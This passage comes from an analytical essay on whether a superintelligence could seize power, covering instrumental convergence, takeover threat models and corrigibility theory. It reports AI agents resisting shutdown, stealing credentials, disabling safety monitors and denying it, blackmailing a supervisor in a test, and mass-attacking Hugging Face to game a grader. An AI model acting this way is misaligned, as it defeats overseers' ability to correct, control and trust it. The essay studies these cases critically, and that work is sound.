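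Thorstad thinks that language models are unlikely to go so badly wrong, because they understand moral reasons. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is good evidence that a language model wouldn't misunderstand the instruction the way AIs do in older stories, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do if only an impermissible method worked.

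In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. He found that agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and give them more choices later, but he found no similar lean towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that taking power from people could reduce an AI's options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. That would restrain an AI whose goals involved dealing with people, but not one that only wanted paper clips.

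Gallow's support for desire preservation conflicts with *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler. They argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, but not to keep those goals. If an AI stops caring about paper clips and so stops making them, it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals, because it no longer has a goal that paper clips would serve.

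They may be right about what rationality requires, but that doesn't help much in predicting what a machine will do. On Monday the AI still wants paper clips, so Häggström's reason for expecting it to keep its goal still applies. The timing problem also arises only for keeping goals, not for surviving or having resources, which an agent needs for the goals it still has.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

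Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence that requires fewer assumptions about goals and situations than the theorems do, though it assumes that the agent maximizes expected value. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that allows everything another position allows and more. If a position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that cares about anything will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it.

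Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then it may be impossible to say which position has more power. In Tarsney's proof of this, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Which is better depends on how easy the agent is to please:

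| What the agent values | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of favoring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. An agent that would accept every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it.

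Near-absolute power is the important exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has no trade-off to make. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power, instrumental convergence is much less useful for predicting what agents will do.

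A rough calculation shows how these conditions affect whether an agent would try to take control. Suppose the agent's success ranges from 0 to 1, and it expects v if it cooperates with people, 1 if it takes control, and 0 if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of succeeding, it gains by trying only when p is greater than v. An agent that can achieve 90% of what it wants by cooperating needs a better than 90% chance, but one that can achieve only 10% would try at 11%. The same agent could therefore cooperate for years and then try to take control when its chances improved, without any change in its goals.

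This calculation leaves out the possibility that an agent objects to taking power in itself, as most people would. Such an agent would need a better chance of success before it tried, or might never try. Tarsney leaves these preferences mostly unexplored, but he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. Developers do know something about their agents, however, because they can train them to be averse to power.

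Critics also compare AI systems to countries, which compete for power without usually trying to destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have estimated the chance that humanity survives AI, agree that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to cause extinction. But they argue that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only when both sides can seriously harm each other. People might have no way to deter a much more capable AI. They add that an AI would have more reason to seek power if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated most of their goals. In the calculation, a lack of deterrence raises p and bad treatment lowers v.

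One agent can also gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses anything. Agents take power from each other only when they want different things and won't give way. An AI could therefore become very powerful without harming people if it shared their aims or deferred to them.

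### Shutdown experiments

AI agents have already disabled shutdown mechanisms, stolen passwords and switched off monitoring. An agent that wanted power might do these things, but so might one that was too determined to finish its task. How developers should respond depends on the cause, because clearer instructions and an acceptable way to give up might be enough to stop an over-persistent agent.

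In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that several models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple tasks. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to complete the tasks and to let someone switch them off. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tested more models with more explicit instructions and found that some still resisted. Models also resisted more often when Palisade told them that they would never run again.

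Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is strong evidence that confusion caused much of the original behavior. If o3 had strongly wanted to survive, a clearer instruction should have made less difference. Palisade's later results show that confusion doesn't explain all of the behavior. The effect of "never run again" looks like self-preservation, although a model trained on human writing might also be imitating how characters in stories respond to such a threat.

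Cappelen and colleagues cite a more dramatic case. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic designed as a test, a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. The test shows that the model could find and use such a strategy, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues explain in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) why such cases are hard to interpret. They compare research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were eager to find human abilities, relied on striking anecdotes, and read too much into what the animals did. A closer study of the chimpanzee Nim found that many of his signs imitated his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the work on AI, including weak controls and a habit of describing models as if they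 had human desires. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what a model "wants" that are based on a few transcripts, but not to doubt that the model did something such as steal a password, whatever its motive.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident happened in July 2026 and was not part of a planned experiment on power-seeking. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what followed. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research.

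About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained that way. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, hoping to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI's scoring didn't depend on how they had found the codes, so they could have got full marks by submitting them.

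Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring or get at its code, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact percentages warrant the kind of caution Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

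Several details count against the idea that the agents had a drive for power or survival. Agents repeatedly ran experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no link between Hugging Face's computers and the test, although an agent that valued power for its own sake would have had reason to stay.

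But the incident is also a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents' final goal was trivial, to pass a test, but in pursuing it they acquired passwords, control of other people's computers, and a large organization with coordinators and recruiters. Some sought access without knowing how they would use it, because they thought it would probably be useful to someone. The agents sought power because they were persistent and the task was hard enough to make power useful, so over-persistence and power-seeking are not alternatives in this case.

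The break-in also weakens Thorstad's reason for optimism about language models. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and concluded, "We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. Moral understanding did have some effect, but only rarely. In one case, an agent considered emailing a researcher from an account it had broken into, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

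The investigation did not cover how training produced this behavior. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so other models might have behaved better.

### OpenAI's other disclosures

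In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish reports of misbehavior by its models. The first six cases came from training or evaluation, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists attempts to conceal mistakes, make up data and act without permission. Most of this looks like trying to appear successful, which is closer to reward-seeking than to a desire for control. But in one case, described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". That could be a bid for independence, but an agent might also delete such a rule because it was in the way of a task.

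On October 20, OpenAI described two cases from its own programming work that bear more directly on power, because the agents had weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not removed it.

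The first agent may have taken its instruction too literally. If the alerts appeared in the chat app, turning them off was one way to obey. The second agent's denial is harder to explain as obedience. It may have been a lie, or the agent may have copied code that lacked the monitor and not noticed. OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. The company says it has no satisfying explanation, and it has not decided whether the two agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

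Developers could test these explanations by changing what the agents have to gain. An over-persistent agent should leave its monitor alone when the monitor doesn't interfere with its work, and should give up extra access once the task is finished. An agent that wanted power for later use would try to avoid the monitor even when it didn't interfere, and to keep the access after the task was done. In the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack and the two October cases, the agents were still working on a task when they overstepped, which fits over-persistence better. This is reassuring only if future tasks don't require much power, but people will want to give a superintelligence their hardest tasks.

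## Would superior intelligence be enough to overpower people?

The last step of the argument for danger is that a superintelligence could take power before people found and corrected the fault. The system would have to be strong enough to do this, and Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives anyone that kind of strength. Five of his arguments are about this point: Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat, the emus, childhood and Gilligan's Island.

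### Cats, emus and castaways

Cegłowski says Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, even if he had spent his career studying cat psychology. He argues that an AI on a server would also have only words to get what it wanted.

Graves replies for MIRI that people differ from cats because we act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone with only a voice or a keyboard can persuade, hire or blackmail us. An AI that needed to get a cat into a carrier could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do it. This is a good answer, because the abilities that make people cleverer than cats also make them easier to influence with words. But the comparison with cats still holds for a person who has firmly decided not to help, because neither arguments nor money will change her mind. The AI would have to manage without her help.

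In Cegłowski's second version, Einstein is muscular enough to grab the cat, but then he is relying on force, and the cat has claws. Graves is right that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. The time matters because intelligence often replaces force with a slower method, which fails if the other side leaves before it works.

Cegłowski cites the emus as a weaker side that won, but Australia barely tried to beat them. In 1932 it sent three soldiers with two machine guns against about 20,000 birds, and soon gave up. Bounties worked much better, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Graves argues more generally that repeated encounters favor the more adaptable side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists can also release mosquitoes with a gene that makes them have only sons,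 which could eventually wipe out a population.

Rats and mosquitoes have survived thousands of years of people trying to kill them. An enemy that is numerous, scattered and quick to hide is hard to eliminate, even for a far more intelligent opponent. The animal comparisons are therefore fairly good evidence that killing every human would be difficult. They are much weaker evidence that people would stay in charge, since emus survive in Australia without any say in where people put farms and fences.

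In the argument from childhood, Cegłowski points out that more intelligent animals stay dependent for longer, so people might have to care for an AI for decades before it could enslave anyone. Graves answers that AlphaGo was about two years old when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, who was 33. Graves guesses that the two had played about the same number of training games. That guess is far too low for AlphaGo, since DeepMind's 2016 paper on the program describes 30 million games that it played against itself. So AlphaGo needed vastly more experience than a person, but could get that experience very quickly.

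It could do so because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody has a perfect simulation of a parliament or a human body, so Cegłowski has a point. But language models learn from the written record of other people's experience, so they don't have to repeat most of it. Developers also have to train only one model, because every copy starts with everything the original learned.

Gilligan's Island is the best of the five arguments. Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. Human history supports him, since people with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a city. Our power over other animals therefore comes largely from accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation. Graves replies that an AI would start with all of humanity's knowledge and could work with copies of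 itself. That would give it the knowledge and much of the cooperation, but it would still need mines, factories and power stations. An AI connected to the economy could use these, but it would lose them without the people who keep the economy running.

Newcomers can sometimes take over a civilization even if they arrive in small numbers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies, argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination would gain enough power to take control of crucial institutions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But most of the army that took it came from local peoples who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Better weapons alone would not have been enough. To do something similar, an AI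 would have to get people's help or the use of their machines.

### Can AI talk people into helping?

Since Cegłowski's talk, researchers have measured how persuasive AI is, mostly by paying people to discuss a political question with a chatbot.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with an AI. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a fixed message written by the AI, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

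AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted about something neutral. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, those that changed people's views most were not reliably those that got the most signatures. This matters for the argument for danger because an AI that needs people's help has to get them to act, and may not have to change their views. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, so the result may not extend to more demanding actions.

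A weakness of all these experiments is that somebody arranged the conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and paid people to use it for ordinary purposes for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to one of two versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other version was unmodified, but some of its users also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

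| | Shift on the attitude scale | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Secret persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen a mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Passing remarks are also much weaker than a real argument. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

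This is reassuring about chatbots that try to shift a whole country's opinions unnoticed, but less so about a superintelligence, which might need help from only a few people in the right places. If one person in a hundred would agree to help an AI do something forbidden, an AI that asked 500 people would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one helper. But if one in a hundred would report it, the chance of being reported would be just as high. An AI that needed secrecy would do better to pay people for jobs that looked ordinary, because they would need very little persuading.

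Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These experiments don't test that prediction, because supporting a basic income or signing a petition about nuclear disarmament doesn't clearly harm the person who does it. The experiments also used models from 2025 and 2026, so they can't show how persuasive a far more capable system would be.

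### Breaking into computers

An AI that can't persuade people to give it access to a system might break in. Cegłowski's pessimism about engineering weakens his own case here. If people can't build a secure webcam, an attacker who is better at finding mistakes than they are at avoiding them will get into many systems.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

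By the fall, people were using AI agents in many more real attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of those may have involved AI. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Most victims were therefore breached because they had left known weaknesses open and AI made it cheaper for attackers to check many targets, not because they faced a superior intelligence.

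Cryptography is a harder test, since experts design it to withstand any attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish the methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms now in use. According to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit summarizes, the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

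Graves conceded in 2017 that no computer could find a 2048-bit key by trying every possibility. But as the December discovery shows, a better mathematician can look for a shortcut. The limit on brute force protects people only if there is no shortcut, and nobody had proved that none exists for the algorithms in question.

The discovery also shows how ability can help defenders. The companies told the US government first, and the weakness does not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. However, replacing cryptography takes months at best, since people have to find and update every system that uses it. An attacker who found such a weakness alone and kept it secret could use it throughout that time.

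### How far ahead can anyone see?

A superintelligence that could foresee how governments and markets would respond to it would have an enormous advantage. Forecasting is the other task at which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools. A computer wins at chess by examining vast numbers of moves, but they argue that in forecasting, a good team can extract nearly all the available information, and that the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

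Their prediction still held at the end of 2026, but only barely. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* provides a better test by comparing teams. On questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

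The next few years should show whether people are already close to the best possible forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor think. If so, the bots should level off near the professionals rather than pull clearly ahead. Even if the bots only ever match the professionals, AI will have an advantage in quantity, because the professionals can consider only so many questions in a day.

Mathematics does set a limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, then a starting error e grows to an unacceptable size E after

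T = d · log₂(E/e) days

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise by only 40. A more intelligent forecaster might find ways to measure better, but would face the same limit. If politics and war are chaotic in this sense, no mind could plan a takeover years ahead in detail.

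One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post about these limits, concludes that an agent can't control what it can't predict. Another replies that people manage many activities so inefficiently that a machine could influence those activities anyway. The second commenter is closer to the truth, because an agent that can keep correcting its course needs to predict only as far as the next correction. A cyclist, for example, stays upright by adjusting constantly, without knowing which bumps are ahead. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to stories in which an AI foresees every countermove in a long secret plan, but it protects people much less from an AI that reacts faster than they do.

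### What thinking cannot hurry

A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting or a patient responding to a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last and largest round of testing before approval, received the drug on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Faster thinking can suggest a better drug or a better trial, but doctors still have to follow patients for a full year to learn how they do over that period.

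Some of this delay comes from rules that an AI seizing power would ignore, and the rest comes from the world itself. In slides for a talk, Narayanan uses medical research as an example of tasks limited by missing knowledge, which more computation alone can't supply.

A simple formula shows how such waits change a contest between an AI and a team of people:

T = W/(s · c) + F

T is the time a project takes, W is the time the team would spend thinking, and F is the time for steps that nobody can hurry. The AI thinks s times as fast as the team, and dividing the work among copies makes the thinking go another c times as fast. Suppose that s and c are both 10, so the AI gets through a year of thinking in under four days:

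| Project with a year of thinking | Fixed steps | People finish in | AI finishes in | AI is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 days | 12.1 months | About a week | 55 times |
| Laboratory research | 12 months | 24 months | 12.1 months | 2 times |
| New factory | 36 months | 48 months | 36.1 months | 1.3 times |

Thinking a hundred times faster would give an AI an overwhelming advantage in software but almost none in construction. Even making it a million times faster would barely change the last two rows. This is a serious objection to stories in which a superintelligence acquires an industrial base within days of emerging.

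An AI could avoid some of the waits by copying itself. Suppose the laboratory work consists of twelve month-long tests, which people run one after another because they have only one laboratory. An AI with twelve laboratories could run all the tests in the first month and finish in about five weeks, 21 times as fast as the team. This wouldn't work if each test depended on the result of the one before. The AI would also need twelve laboratories, people to work in them, and many more people to supply the chemicals and electricity without questioning what they were for.

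The AI could save even more time by using what already exists. Building a factory takes three years, but taking over the computers that run an existing one might take a week, and persuading its owner to let the AI run it might take one meeting. The fixed steps therefore mainly protect people against an AI that has to build everything itself.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor center their case on this dependence on access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide "intelligence" into capability, what a system is able to do, and power, roughly how far it can change the world around it. In their view, a more capable system doesn't automatically get more power, because people and institutions decide what it is allowed to access. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary (2025), they expect control to remain mostly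 with people and organizations, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

The distinction between intelligence and power exposes a gap in many arguments for danger. A brilliant prisoner may have none of the power that lets a mediocre president start a war. Institutions also change slowly, however good the technology is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the enormous costs. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

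*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that recursive self-improvement within two to ten years will produce models so capable that such calculations no longer matter. That conclusion is too quick, because a more capable AI still can't make a year-long trial finish in a week. But limits that depend on permission differ from physical ones, because somebody can give permission or fail to stop a system from acting without it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

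Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow institutions is also weaker for attacks than for unemployment. They concede in a 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. A hospital may need years to make good use of AI, but its computers can be vulnerable to attackers using AI as soon as the technology is available. For such dangers, they rely on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that cooperated in it.

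The more basic difficulty is that people willingly hand over access, because an agent that can't open the company's files or run its programs is of little use. Suppose an agent finishes a task in an hour and a person needs four hours to check the result. In an eight-hour day, a company that checks everything gets two results from each reviewer, while a competitor that checks nothing gets eight from each agent. The competitor keeps its advantage until the harm from a mistake outweighs the time saved. The OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring in October had legitimate access to the code. Familiarity may also make people less careful. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users' average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly in the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, before some of them received the version with secret instructions.

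Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people are free to grant access slowly and withdraw it when something goes wrong. This is true, and it is why they present their view partly as a recommendation. But safety then depends on what people choose to do with AI, and they have more reason to grant it access as it becomes more capable. So although capability and power are different, an AI's power tends to grow with its capability.

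### Must everyone die?

In 2025 a team at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

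The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by either of the other two, though each would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
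- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He does not conclude that developers should stop, because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI.

The study helps correct the idea that a superintelligence could wipe people out as soon as it chose to. The fourth requirement is especially demanding, because an AI that killed everyone before robots could run the power stations, chip factories and mines would eventually stop working. If it cared about its future, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive at least until robots could do that work.

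However, Vermeer says that RAND did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, so even a disaster that killed billions of people would not have qualified. The first requirement also fits the argument for danger poorly, because the paper-clip maximizer would kill people only as a side effect. It would still need enormous control over the physical world.

It would be easier for an AI to take control from people than to make them extinct, because living people would keep the power stations running for it. The AI might not need to hide, either. If a country relied on one AI system to manage its electricity, food deliveries and defenses, the system could be almost impossible to remove, because switching it off would do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

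## Could people find and correct the errors in time?

A superintelligence with a bad goal would do little harm if people found and corrected the fault while they still could. In his argument from Slavic pessimism, Cegłowski says that people get even simple machines wrong, such as webcams. He also cites Ethereum, a network that runs contracts as computer programs, where someone immediately exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Even code that experts have audited heavily and used for years can contain crippling errors. So he doesn't believe anyone could write flawless values into a mind that then rewrites itself thousands of times.

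This supports the case for danger as much as it undermines promises of safety, so it reassures only someone who already rejects another step in the argument for danger, as Cegłowski does.

In MIRI's reply, Graves proposes avoiding the need for perfection by building corrigible systems with limited tasks and small side effects. He adds that modest goals may be easier to get right, and that mistakes in them may be less dangerous.

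Suppose a design has 100 parts, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that every part is right is only about 37%. But if people can stop the system and repair any faults they find, most of the parts don't have to be right the first time. The outcome then depends mainly on the part that makes the system accept correction.

### A button the agent doesn't care about

It is surprisingly hard to specify an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

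Roughly, one of the theorems is that an agent will nearly always have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed if it can compare any two outcomes, ranks them consistently and cares about small improvements. For example, an agent might earn a company $1,000 if it runs all day and $400 if someone shuts it down at noon. It is indifferent to the button only if it values these two futures exactly equally. If it does, and a customer then offers one more dollar for the afternoon's work, the agent must prefer running all day to shutting down at noon, because it prefers $1,001 to $1,000. It then has a slight reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the afternoon's work paid a dollar less instead, the agent would have a slight reason to press the button itself.

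A designer could keep adjusting an agent's rewards so that it always expects as much reward from being shut down as from carrying on. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this idea in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and found that such an agent would have no reason to keep its shutdown button working. It might let the button break or build other machines without one.

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes, which decision theorists call completeness. His agent would have preferences only between futures in which it shuts down at the same time. It would rather earn $1,001 than $1,000 in a full day, and $401 than $400 in a morning, but it would have no preference between working a morning and working a full day, even if one of them earned an extra dollar. Similarly, a person who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually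 still can't choose when the law firm adds ten dollars to its offer. Thornley argues that, given some further assumptions about how the agent handles risk, it would work well while it ran but would sacrifice nothing to change how long it ran.

This proposal is a good reply to the claim that a capable agent must resist shutdown. It is less clear that developers can train a powerful system to have such preferences. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained very simple agents to have them, but those agents only moved around a small grid. The proposal also covers only shutdown, and an agent that never interferes with the shutdown button can still do a great deal of damage before anyone decides to press it.

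The theorems show that a developer can't assume an agent will leave its shutdown button alone just because nobody gave it a goal of survival. They don't prove that today's models will resist shutdown. A language model may not have complete or consistent preferences, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance in the shutdown experiments.

### One attempt that has to work

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is that correction has to work the first time. As long as an AI is too weak to defeat people, developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, people may not survive a serious mistake. Developers have to invent and test all their methods on the weaker AIs, and those methods then have to work the first time they are used on a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which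 engineers can test on the ground but can't go and repair after launch.

More tests on weak systems wouldn't necessarily help, because a strong system has a better chance of winning a fight against its developers. An agent that cooperates only because it would lose behaves just like an agent that shares its developers' aims, until its chances improve.

Experts have been badly wrong about a new kind of machine before. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. As Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They knew that the bomb's lithium-6 would turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they believed that its lithium-7 would do nothing. The lithium-7 quickly turned into tritium too, and the extra fuel more than doubled the yield. Fallout exposed more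 than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused deaths, though the number of deaths is disputed.

The designers were experienced. The United States had already set off a large hydrogen device in 1952, but it used liquid deuterium as fuel instead of lithium. Its success gave them evidence about much of the physics, but none about lithium-7. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a method used on AI will likewise pass every test on systems that lack the one ingredient that makes it fail.

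Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about igniting the atmosphere, a question that Cegłowski cites because they got it right. The two cases suggest that excellent physicists working from well-understood laws can be right about one dangerous question and wrong about another, and AI researchers have no such laws to work from.

Castle Bravo supports the single-attempt argument only if a failure of superintelligence would be like burning the atmosphere, with no one left to correct the mistake, and if no small experiment could reveal the fault in advance. The test was a disaster for the people under the fallout, but the designers corrected their calculations and tested more bombs that same spring. Someone could also have found the mistake beforehand by firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 in a laboratory.

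### Small steps and early failures

Critics of the single-attempt argument expect AI to improve in small steps rather than one great leap. Developers release a somewhat more capable model every few months, and faults such as cheating on tests have already appeared in models far too weak to threaten humanity. If this continues, the first dangerous system will closely resemble a slightly weaker one that people have already studied.

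Developing AI in small steps could reduce the chance that safety methods fail on a system that could resist correction. Suppose there is a 40% chance that today's methods will break down somewhere between current models and the first such system. If developers cover that distance in a single jump, there is a 40% chance that the methods fail on that system. If they take ten equally risky steps instead, and notice and repair each breakdown before taking the next step, the chance of a breakdown on the last step is only about 5%.

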